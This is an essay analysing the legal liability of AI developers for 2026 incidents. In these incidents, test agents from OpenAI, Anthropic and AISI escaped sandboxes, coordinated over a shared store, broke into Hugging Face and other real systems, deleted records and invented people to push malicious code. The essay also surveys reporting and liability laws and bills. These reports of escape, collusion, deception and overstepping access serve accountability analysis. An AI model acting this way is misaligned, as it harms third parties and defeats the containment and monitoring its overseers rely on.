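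Late discovery should count against the monitoring that missed the event, though the search that eventually found it should earn some credit. That credit can reduce a penalty, but it can't excuse harm that earlier detection would have prevented.

### Who must be told, and when

On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic's report to the State Department, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded that all AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. ("Super Intelligence" is the American government's new official term for AI.) Its leaders said this was "not optional". But they issued the demand as a statement, and Curi and colleagues note that it did not make clear how the government would enforce it or what the penalties would be. It also didn't define an incident. It is unclear whether a developer that ignored the demand would break any law. The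 demand may matter more as evidence, because after October 2026 no American developer can easily say it didn't know that the government expected prompt disclosure.

Statutes are more precise and much narrower.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
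| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents, under a law modelled largely on California's | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| The EU's AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's definition covers deaths and injuries that result from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls is covered only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

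Under that wording, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may not have been reportable. Stealing data or entering a company's servers without injuring anyone doesn't fit the parts of the definition about death, injury or catastrophe. The part about deception would apply only if someone showed that the models deceived OpenAI itself and that this demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's visa forms and police tip fit the definition even less. The European code comes closer to covering the break-in because it sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, though lawyers could dispute whether the duty extends to an accident in a company's own testing.

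A developer that says it met every reporting duty may therefore have had very little to report. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so it never starts for a developer that never looks at its logs. Courts can correct for this by asking when a reasonable developer would have discovered the incident, even if the statute doesn't use that test.

These laws require reports to governments, but the people harmed often need the information more. The clinic's supplier would probably not have to report the lost allergy records to California. It should still call the clinic at once so that the clinic can warn its doctors. American product law often requires sellers to warn customers about dangers discovered after a sale if a reasonable seller would do so. If the supplier knew about the deletion for a week before the patient received penicillin and didn't warn the clinic, it would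 have a very weak defence, however surprising the deletion was.

### Records that can prove diligence later

Missing records hurt whoever has the burden of proof, which is the developer in a prosecution for a due-diligence offence but usually the patient in a negligence claim. Courts have ways to prevent a company from exploiting this. In American federal courts, if a company deletes electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit so that the other side can't use them, the judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable to the company.

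On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) explains that prosecutors should consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and knew, and of what the system did. They should also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems. The law firm Haynes Boone notes that prosecutors had been asking since 2024 how quickly a company could detect and correct bad decisions by AI.

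The new guidance creates no legal obligations and doesn't require a particular method of record-keeping. It offers companies some comfort, since unexpected behaviour by an AI system is not by itself a crime. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes the department's view that detection allowing "timely remediation and self-reporting" can strongly support a finding that a programme worked. People will argue over what counts as "timely" in cases like the police tip. The department also warned that telling a system to "follow the law" doesn't prove a programme effective, and the gap in Claude's instructions about forms illustrates why.

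A developer that expects to defend its conduct should keep at least:

- the version of the model, with its tools, permissions and instructions
- the agent's commands and their results, with times
- each alert, who read it, when, and what they decided
- changes to the alert rules, with the reasons for them
- the dates when it discovered, confirmed and disclosed each incident

A few weeks is too short a time for a company that tests dangerous abilities to keep its logs, since Anthropic's January break-in came to light only in August. But detailed logs from a clinic may contain medical secrets, and many customers ask for "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Robinson says prosecutors should ask whether choosing this was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. The clinic's supplier could record that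 its agent erased 4,000 files from a certain folder at 2.14 p.m. without keeping their contents, or it could leave the full log with the clinic. Either would be much easier to defend than keeping nothing.

Customers may come to insist on such records. The OCC, which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, with separate parts on performance monitoring, documentation and reporting. The framework doesn't apply to developers, but a bank that has to satisfy its examiners will probably want its suppliers to provide the logs it needs.

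Companies often ask lawyers to run the investigation after an incident, partly to keep the findings secret. Legal privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related American rule protects documents prepared for litigation, but neither protects the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a company could withhold what its employees had told its lawyers, but the government could still question the same employees about what happened.

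An investigator's report may not be protected from disclosure either. After a hacker stole data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers received a report on the breach from the security firm Mandiant. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because it would have commissioned a very similar one for business reasons anyway. An Ontario court held in 2024 that LifeLabs, a medical testing company, could not withhold facts about a data breach as privileged merely because they appeared in its investigators' reports.

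Privilege can also weaken the defence, because a developer generally can't tell a court that a thorough investigation proves its diligence and then refuse to produce it. It's usually better for engineers to keep an ordinary factual record of what happened and what they changed, and for lawyers to give their advice in separate documents. The developer can then show a court the record without disclosing the advice.

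Redaction also limits the use of records. Anthropic left the affected organisations out of its October report at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail about each case for the same reason. Those are good reasons, but a developer should keep the complete version for a judge, along with a list of what it removed and why. If only the published version survives, the developer may have lost evidence it needs to defend itself.

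## Two incidents of 2026 judged under each rule

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. No court appears to have ruled on either company's conduct by early December, so the verdicts given here under the four rules are only those that seem most likely. Most of the facts come from the companies' own accounts, and a court with the full records might decide differently.

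Ordinary hacking laws require intent, which neither company seems to have had. Suppose instead that a statute makes a company guilty if an AI system it is running enters someone else's computer without permission. Legislators could write this as an absolute-liability or a due-diligence offence.

### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that it did not intend to release. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could fetch software from a shared internal store. Agents had begun leaving each other messages in this store during earlier training, and they later used flaws in it to get out.

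The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message in the store, asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing recorded |
| 26 May | Used a flaw in the store to reach the internet | Around this date, an internal team observed the messages and the forbidden internet access |
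| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | A security alert led responders to the ExploitGym run and its message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | After a second alert, responders found the compromise, took the store offline and closed the flaw |
| 7 July | Began new ExploitGym tasks | Resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nothing recorded |
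| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing recorded |
| 19–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | A third alert led to an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face |

The agents ran code in 41 of Hugging Face's server processes for handling datasets, read private data and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

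*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best outside count of the agents. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Bad luck can explain why a developer missed one run, but not why it missed 700 agents working together for days.

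The inquiry would help a court much less in deciding whether OpenAI took enough care, because its terms excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators had six days on site. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, although they found those agents often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

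### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI can say that it built a real barrier and that the agents got through it by finding a flaw nobody knew about. Each agent ran in its own isolated environment. When one tried to reach the internet directly on 9 July, the network controls blocked it. The agent got out only by attacking the store, which ran another company's software.

OpenAI's response to the June compromise also looks fairly good. It took the store offline on the day it found the problem. By the next day it had closed the flaw, stopped giving new runs the shared login that the agents had abused, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The agents that escaped in July used a different flaw.

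OpenAI also had a serious reason for switching off some of the usual safeguards. It was measuring what the models could do, and it uses the results to decide what protections a model needs. It calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. It could argue that even a developer who expected one agent to cheat would not have expected hundreds to divide up the work.

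After the incident, OpenAI also measured how often a model compromised computer systems it was supposed to leave alone during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products for customers. That supports the argument that the danger came from unusual test conditions.

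The same result could hurt OpenAI, though, because it suggests that an easy precaution was available. A court would want to know whether the product's instructions would have spoiled the test. They might not have, since an agent can attack its assigned target at full strength while obeying an instruction to leave everything else alone. OpenAI could reply that it learned the size of the effect only afterwards. A 100-fold cut also would not have guaranteed safety, because if it had reduced 700 attackers to 7, those 7 might still have got in.

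### The case against OpenAI

OpenAI could have planned for the agents to find a flaw without knowing which one, because it was testing whether its models could break software while relying on software to contain them. This weakens the excuse that the flaw was unknown. By July, OpenAI also knew that agents had already taken over this particular store.

A claimant might cite *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the tests, as a published warning. *ExploitGym* gave each agent one flaw to exploit and hid a code, called a flag, that the agent could reach only by a successful attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but it reached 90 of them through a flaw other than the one it was given. The paper came out in May 2026, and two of its authors worked at OpenAI.

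The paper is good evidence that agents ignored the assigned route, but poor evidence that they would escape the test environment, because in the cases it describes they attacked other weak points in the software they had been given to attack. A lawyer who told a jury that the paper showed agents escaping would be overstating its findings.

The paper's remarks about impossible tasks are more damaging. Wang and colleagues warned that some of the flaws might not be exploitable at all, and described agents that decided a flaw was unexploitable and then looked for new ways in. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Removing the unsolved tasks, or letting an agent report that a task was impossible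 and stop, would have taken away much of the reason to cheat.

OpenAI's own warnings matter most. A court could find the intrusion more or less foreseeable depending on how broadly it describes it, but "agents cut off from the internet may use the shared store to get around the block" is specific enough to act on. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders found that agents were using the store both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. OpenAI could have given each agent a separate store or monitored traffic through the shared one.

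The responders' findings don't seem to have reached the leaders responsible for incident response. According to OpenAI, those leaders did not realise in early July that the message board existed or why the agents' messages mattered. This may explain the decision to restart the test but doesn't excuse it, because Canadian courts expect a company to have a proper system for preventing the offence. That system should ensure that whoever decides whether to restart a test knows what went wrong the last time.

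The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to defend. OpenAI had found an administrator-level compromise only two days earlier, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. Waiting would have done little harm, because these were internal tests and no customer would have lost access to a product.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That system is broader than the one it had in July. But OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents, so it knew how to do this, though it had mostly not extended the monitoring to research tests.

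OpenAI would have had a respectable due-diligence defence if the agents had attacked Hugging Face in mid-May, but a weak one after the alert of 27 June. The defence would probably fail for an intrusion that began on 11 July, after the compromise and the restart. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The responders' finding on 27 June was clear at the time, even though hindsight makes old signals look clearer than they were.

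### Anthropic's belief that its tests were sealed

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Within a day it had found three incidents. All three occurred in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular, that were connected to the internet when they should not have been. A fourth incident, from January, turned up in August.

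Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the damage from the first three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security firm's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application.

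Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. If that had been true, every target would have been fictional and no offence would have occurred. Anthropic could therefore plead a reasonable mistake of fact, a defence that seldom fits unforeseen AI behaviour this well. A court would assess the company's own mistake, so it would not have to decide what Claude believed.

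Anthropic's belief was almost certainly honest, since it would have had little reason to give its models false information about the connection. The belief was arguably reasonable too. Anthropic had been running cybersecurity tests since February 2025, mostly in environments with no internet connection, and it had hired a specialist to build the environments at issue here. The city of Greater Sudbury escaped conviction partly because it had relied on an experienced contractor.

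But the city had relied on its contractor for expertise it lacked. Anthropic had plenty of expertise, and could have checked the connection by having a test machine try to open a public web page. A company that receives wrong results from a laboratory usually can't find the error so easily. A belief this easy to check and this dangerous if wrong is hard to call reasonable if nobody checked it.

Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with its partner, and the outcome could depend on what the two companies told each other. If Irregular had confirmed in writing that the exercises were sealed, Anthropic would have a much better defence, but if each had assumed the other was dealing with it, a Canadian court would probably call that passivity. Irregular began its own investigation, and Anthropic has agreed to one by METR, with access to Anthropic's staff and to records from outside the period of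 the incidents. Either investigation might establish what the companies told each other.

The belief also had to stay reasonable as evidence against it built up. The first known break-in happened in January, and the others happened in April or later. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the logs recorded the models reaching real systems. Anthropic accepts that it could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that checking the connections and monitoring the tests live would have helped it find the problem sooner. It would therefore have a stronger defense against a charge based on the January incident than against one based on the last.

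In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. By September it had concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also said it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. A developer that publishes a quick explanation should mark it as provisional, because a claimant may later quote it alongside the correction.

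The revised explanation doesn't affect whether Anthropic was reasonable to think the tests were sealed, but it makes relying on that belief alone look worse. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both faults in earlier models, and it was running these tests without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so safety depended heavily on a barrier that nobody had checked. It also couldn't count on a model to stop by itself. The research model stopped once it identified its target as real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the incident, it usually kept attacking.

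On the published facts, Anthropic's defence would probably fail too, though a specific assurance from Irregular could change that. Anthropic had no working barrier to the internet, but its staff don't appear to have noticed any sign of this before July. OpenAI had a substantial barrier but didn't respond properly to signs that agents were getting through it. A judge might reasonably regard OpenAI's fault as more serious because it had warning.

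Anthropic's response should count in its favour at sentencing. Anthropic told Irregular and started contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

### When the tester did not make the model

The UK's AISI had an incident of its own while testing other companies' models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, which was its normal practice. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 carried out 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

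AISI could not claim to have been mistaken about the internet connection. It did not expect the agents to use the internet against real people, but that was a bad prediction rather than a mistake of fact, so it would have to prove reasonable care. Staff responded quickly, shutting down every run within an hour of noticing unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. But AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it admits that it didn't reconsider the risks of open internet access soon enough as models improved. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement and two days after Anthropic had stopped its own tests.

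Anthropic, which made Mythos 5, would be in a better position than AISI. The invented offence applies to whoever is running the system, which was AISI, and Anthropic has pointed out that AISI deliberately gave the model internet access. A negligence claim against either of them would probably fail for lack of harm. If the malicious code had got through, Anthropic would have had to explain why it supplied the model without filters, on what conditions, and whether it had told AISI what it knew about the model's recklessness. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about safe testing.

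In some of AISI's runs, a badly written prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI's agents had been stuck on tasks that no model had solved, and the Anthropic model in the January incident broke into outside systems when it was unable to abandon its task. Testers who now give an agent an impossible task and no way to stop will have trouble claiming to be surprised when it tries solutions that aren't permitted.

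### The likely results under the four rules

| Rule | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's connected tests |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute-liability offence | Guilty once the prosecutor proves the intrusion | Guilty, and its mistake about the connection could only reduce the sentence |
| Due-diligence offence | Probably guilty, mainly because it restarted the tests after repeated warnings | Probably guilty, unless it had a specific assurance from its partner that it had good reason to trust |
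| Negligence | Carelessness is likely, but American law may not let Hugging Face recover purely financial losses | Much the same, with a somewhat better claim for the company whose records the model deleted |
| Liability without fault | Probably not liable under existing American doctrine, but liable under a statute that covered data theft | The same, though Anthropic might recover part of the cost from its partner |

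The result under absolute liability is especially awkward for Anthropic because the company found the incidents by searching its own records, and its announcement of them would amount to admitting liability.

Negligence looks easier to prove than usual because both companies have published so much of the evidence against themselves. It is harder to establish that they owed the victims a duty. Hugging Face's losses are probably mainly the cost of investigating the attack, replacing credentials and repairing its systems, and American negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses. Courts disagree about whether destroyed data counts as damaged property, so the company that lost records can argue that its loss wasn't purely financial, which Hugging Face may not be able to do.

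Hugging Face would also have to prove causation, which would be easier for some of OpenAI's mistakes than for others. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion, because other agents could have done the same thing in a later run. Hugging Face would have a simpler argument about the restart on 7 July, because the agents that attacked it were working on tests that OpenAI ran after that date. If California law applied, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its agents had acted autonomously.

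Liability without fault would remove most of this dispute, including the questions of who knew about the message board and what Irregular had told Anthropic. But these were mainly thefts of data, so a legislature would probably have to extend the existing American doctrine before the victims could rely on it.

OpenAI already faces lawsuits. A public interest law group filed one on 29 September, which *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) presents as a landmark. The group alleges in a California state court that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The group may have to explain why it can sue over an attack on somebody else.

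Whether OpenAI "knew" depends on whose knowledge counts. Its responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders handling the July compromise apparently did not. This might not matter in an ordinary negligence claim, where it is enough that the company should have known.

California opened its own investigation in August. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) announced a demand for information at the end of September, and the attorney general sued on 16 November. The state blames the hack on a lack of safeguards, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (LAist, 2026). The accusation quoted in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) also mentions monitoring, so what the internal team saw in May and the alert of 27 June are likely to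 be important evidence.

The law group wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. For an order like that, what OpenAI does now matters at least as much as what it did in July. The company says it expects staff to pause any activity that triggers a severe alert from one of its new monitors, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like that would have required the on-call staff to stop the run on 27 June, because the alert was real.

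## What laws and bills accept as proof of care

No statute settles whether following OpenAI's new rule about pausing after a severe alert would help the company in court, even if the rule is good practice. Legislators can answer such questions in advance by defining what counts as care and what legal benefit a careful defendant receives. The table shows how each option would apply to the clinic's supplier, assuming the supplier did everything the law required.

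| Legal effect of the required conduct | Result for the supplier | Laws and bills |
|---|---|---|
| None | It is liable anyway | The ARCH Act, a model bill; in claims for harm, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
| Mitigating factor | It is liable but may pay a smaller penalty | Colorado's SB 26-189; parts of the EU's AI Act |
| Evidence of care | The court weighs it with everything else | California's vetoed SB 1047; the federal AI LEAD Act, a bill |
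| Presumption of care | It wins unless the other side proves carelessness | Colorado's repealed SB 24-205 |
| Full defence | It wins if it proves what the defence requires | Texas's HB 149; Canada's lapsed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act |
| Immunity | It wins without anyone examining its care | The federal RISE Act, a bill |

### No effect

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers of the most advanced models pay for catastrophes "without regard to fault". The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, over $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths can be added together over 12 months and across a developer's models, so 100 separate patient deaths could qualify.

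Nobody would have to certify the developer's precautions, because they would not affect its liability. But developers of models that anyone can download would be liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of release. That rule invites disputes over whether a catastrophe could have been foreseen, which the rest of the bill avoids.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Its sponsors could still add or remove a defence of reasonable care before introducing the bill.

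California's SB 53 requires precautions but gives developers no protection from liability. Under the law, frontier model developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including dangerous abilities, outside assessment and its own staff's use of its models. Nobody certifies that the approach is adequate. The Act also leaves all duties under other laws in place, so a developer that follows its framework fully can still lose a negligence claim.

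Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. An earlier version allowed $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

SB 53 is also poorly suited to unforeseen behaviour, because it defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one. It excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it provides no due-diligence defence for a developer penalised for breaking its own framework. A developer's safest response is therefore to make few, vague promises in that framework.

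New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to implement, publish and follow frameworks, much as in California (Davis Polk, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts. New York could become more demanding, because its Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026) and might use it to say what a good framework contains.

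### A smaller penalty

A new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation that seems fixable before suing, but can sue without giving that time if the violation was knowing or repeated. If a violation comes to light during a lawsuit, a court may reduce the penalty because the company fixed it within 60 days of written notice.

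The rule rewards repair rather than prevention, and repair is of little use when an agent has erased the only copy of something. Complying with the Act is expressly no defence under any other law. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The Act is due to start on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it.

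Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only for an intentional or negligent breach. A provider that took reasonable care should therefore escape the fine. If the Commission imposes one, it must take account of any commitments the provider made under the Act's voluntary code of practice. For most other companies, national authorities treat negligence or intent as one of several factors in deciding whether to fine them and how much.

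The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks makers of the most powerful models to write a safety framework, assess serious risks, reduce them and report to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and other companies have to show that they use an adequate alternative. Once official European standards exist, companies that follow them will be presumed to comply. Until then, the AI Office has to judge whether a company's own assessment was good enough.

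Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the EU AI Act. The proposal behind it mainly concerned high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models was due to begin in August 2026. These fines don't compensate anyone, so an injured patient would still have to bring a claim under national law or the new product rules.

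### Evidence for a court to weigh

California's SB 1047 changed considerably before it failed. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, described the May 2024 version, which gave developers two ways to comply. A developer could certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility of certain dangerous abilities, and an honest, reasonable mistake about this would not break the law. Otherwise, it had to adopt safeguards, including a way to shut the model down and a written protocol giving "reasonable assurance" against disaster. The first route closely resembles the reasonable mistake branch of the Canadian defence, and the second closely resembles the reasonable care branch.

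The final version required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of disaster. It required courts to consider how good the developer's safety protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed risks. These factors were not conclusive. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, but a court would have decided what reasonable care meant.

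Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would require courts to treat an AI system that breaks a safety statute or regulation as defective with respect to the risk that the rule addressed. If the system complies, the court could consider this but still find a defect. This asymmetry is sensible because a regulator can more easily identify one dangerous practice than list everything a safe product needs.

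The bill would let claimants sue for negligent design, among other things. They could also hold a developer liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if the developer "exercised all possible care". The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a failure would not be exempt just because it was unexpected. It also covers purely financial losses, which American negligence law often doesn't.

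Hugging Face might still have trouble using it. The section on who may sue lists individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general, but not companies. The main tests for a defect also apply to the product as it was when the developer sold or distributed it, but OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, another model bill, gives courts a much longer list of evidence. Courts would consider whether a human could realistically have stopped the model, whether the developer tested those controls under realistic conditions, and whether it retested after major changes. Keeping up with the state of the art would not be enough if the developer fell short of the practices on the list. Developers would have to keep their records for at least six years. If the relevant records for any factor were missing, a court could assume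 the developer fell short on it, which might help the clinic's patient more than the rest of the list.

### A presumption of care

Colorado's first AI law, which legislators replaced in May 2026 before it took effect, went further. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a developer had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by systems that made important decisions. It also had to give customers documents describing the system's limits and how the developer had evaluated it, publish a summary of how it managed the risks, and report newly discovered discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. If the developer did all this, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

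The presumption was weaker than it sounds. Someone who accuses a company of carelessness normally has to prove it, so the presumption mainly meant that the attorney general needed evidence beyond the paperwork. It didn't apply in private lawsuits. Most of the required conduct was documentation and disclosure, which a developer can do well even when its product is badly designed.

### A full defence

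Texas's AI law, *H.B. No. 149*, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state. A defendant is not liable for a violation that it discovers by certain methods, including testing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a company can't cure.

Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* treats substantial compliance with a NIST risk framework as a separate way to avoid liability. The statute seems narrower, because it mentions the framework as a condition for companies that discover a violation through an internal review. A company that adopts the framework and finds no violation should be wary of relying on the broader reading.

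The Texas defence encourages companies to look for violations, but it doesn't measure care, because it depends on whether they find one. It may protect a developer that found a problem with a single lucky test, but not one that tested thoroughly and missed it. It also has little to do with unforeseen behaviour, since the Act's main prohibitions cover systems that someone built or used for a bad purpose, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully.

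Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have come much closer to the defence in *Sault Ste. Marie*. Its main duties were to assess the risks of "high-impact" systems, reduce them and monitor the results. The government planned to define "high-impact" later by regulation. Breaching these duties would have been an offence, with fines for companies of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater. The accused could have avoided conviction by proving that it had exercised due diligence to prevent the offence, but no outside body would have certified that diligence in advance. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

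### Immunity

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. According to VentureBeat (2025), the developer must publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, its known failures, and a model card that describes its training data, evaluations, intended uses and limits. The developer must update all of these within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a flaw, and loses the protection if it misses the deadline or acts recklessly.

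None of these conditions requires the model to be safe. A developer that ran three weak tests and described them honestly might qualify. The developer only has to disclose the failures it knows about, so its protection could be most valuable against failures it never looked for. A court could still find extreme neglect reckless, but ordinary carelessness would go unpunished.

The bill leaves professionals liable for their own mistakes. That makes some sense when a doctor can check an AI system's diagnosis, but not when an allergy record no longer exists and the doctor has nothing to check. The clinic's supplier might not qualify anyway, because clearing disk space isn't practicing medicine.

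Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which advised on the bill, tentatively endorsed it but worried that developers could keep their instructions secret by accepting liability, that 30 days might be too long in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much. The first worry seems the least troubling for an injured person, who could then sue as usual. Neither the RISE Act nor the AI LEAD Act has become law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

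### Slabe's offence of failing to prevent AI harm

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) adapts Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud. Its version requires only a harmful AI system, rather than a human fraudster.

| Part of the offence | Who must prove it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct by an AI system caused harm above a set threshold | The prosecutor | How high the threshold is, and which losses count |
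| The defendant developed and deployed the system | The prosecutor | Whether lending a model to an outside tester is deployment |
| The defendant took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm | The defendant | What was reasonable |

Prosecutors don't have to show that the AI system knew or intended anything. They also don't have to match its conduct to an existing crime such as hacking, which would be difficult to do with software. Deployment includes use inside the company, so the offence would cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, but not the clinic or a tester such as AISI that ran a model it hadn't made.

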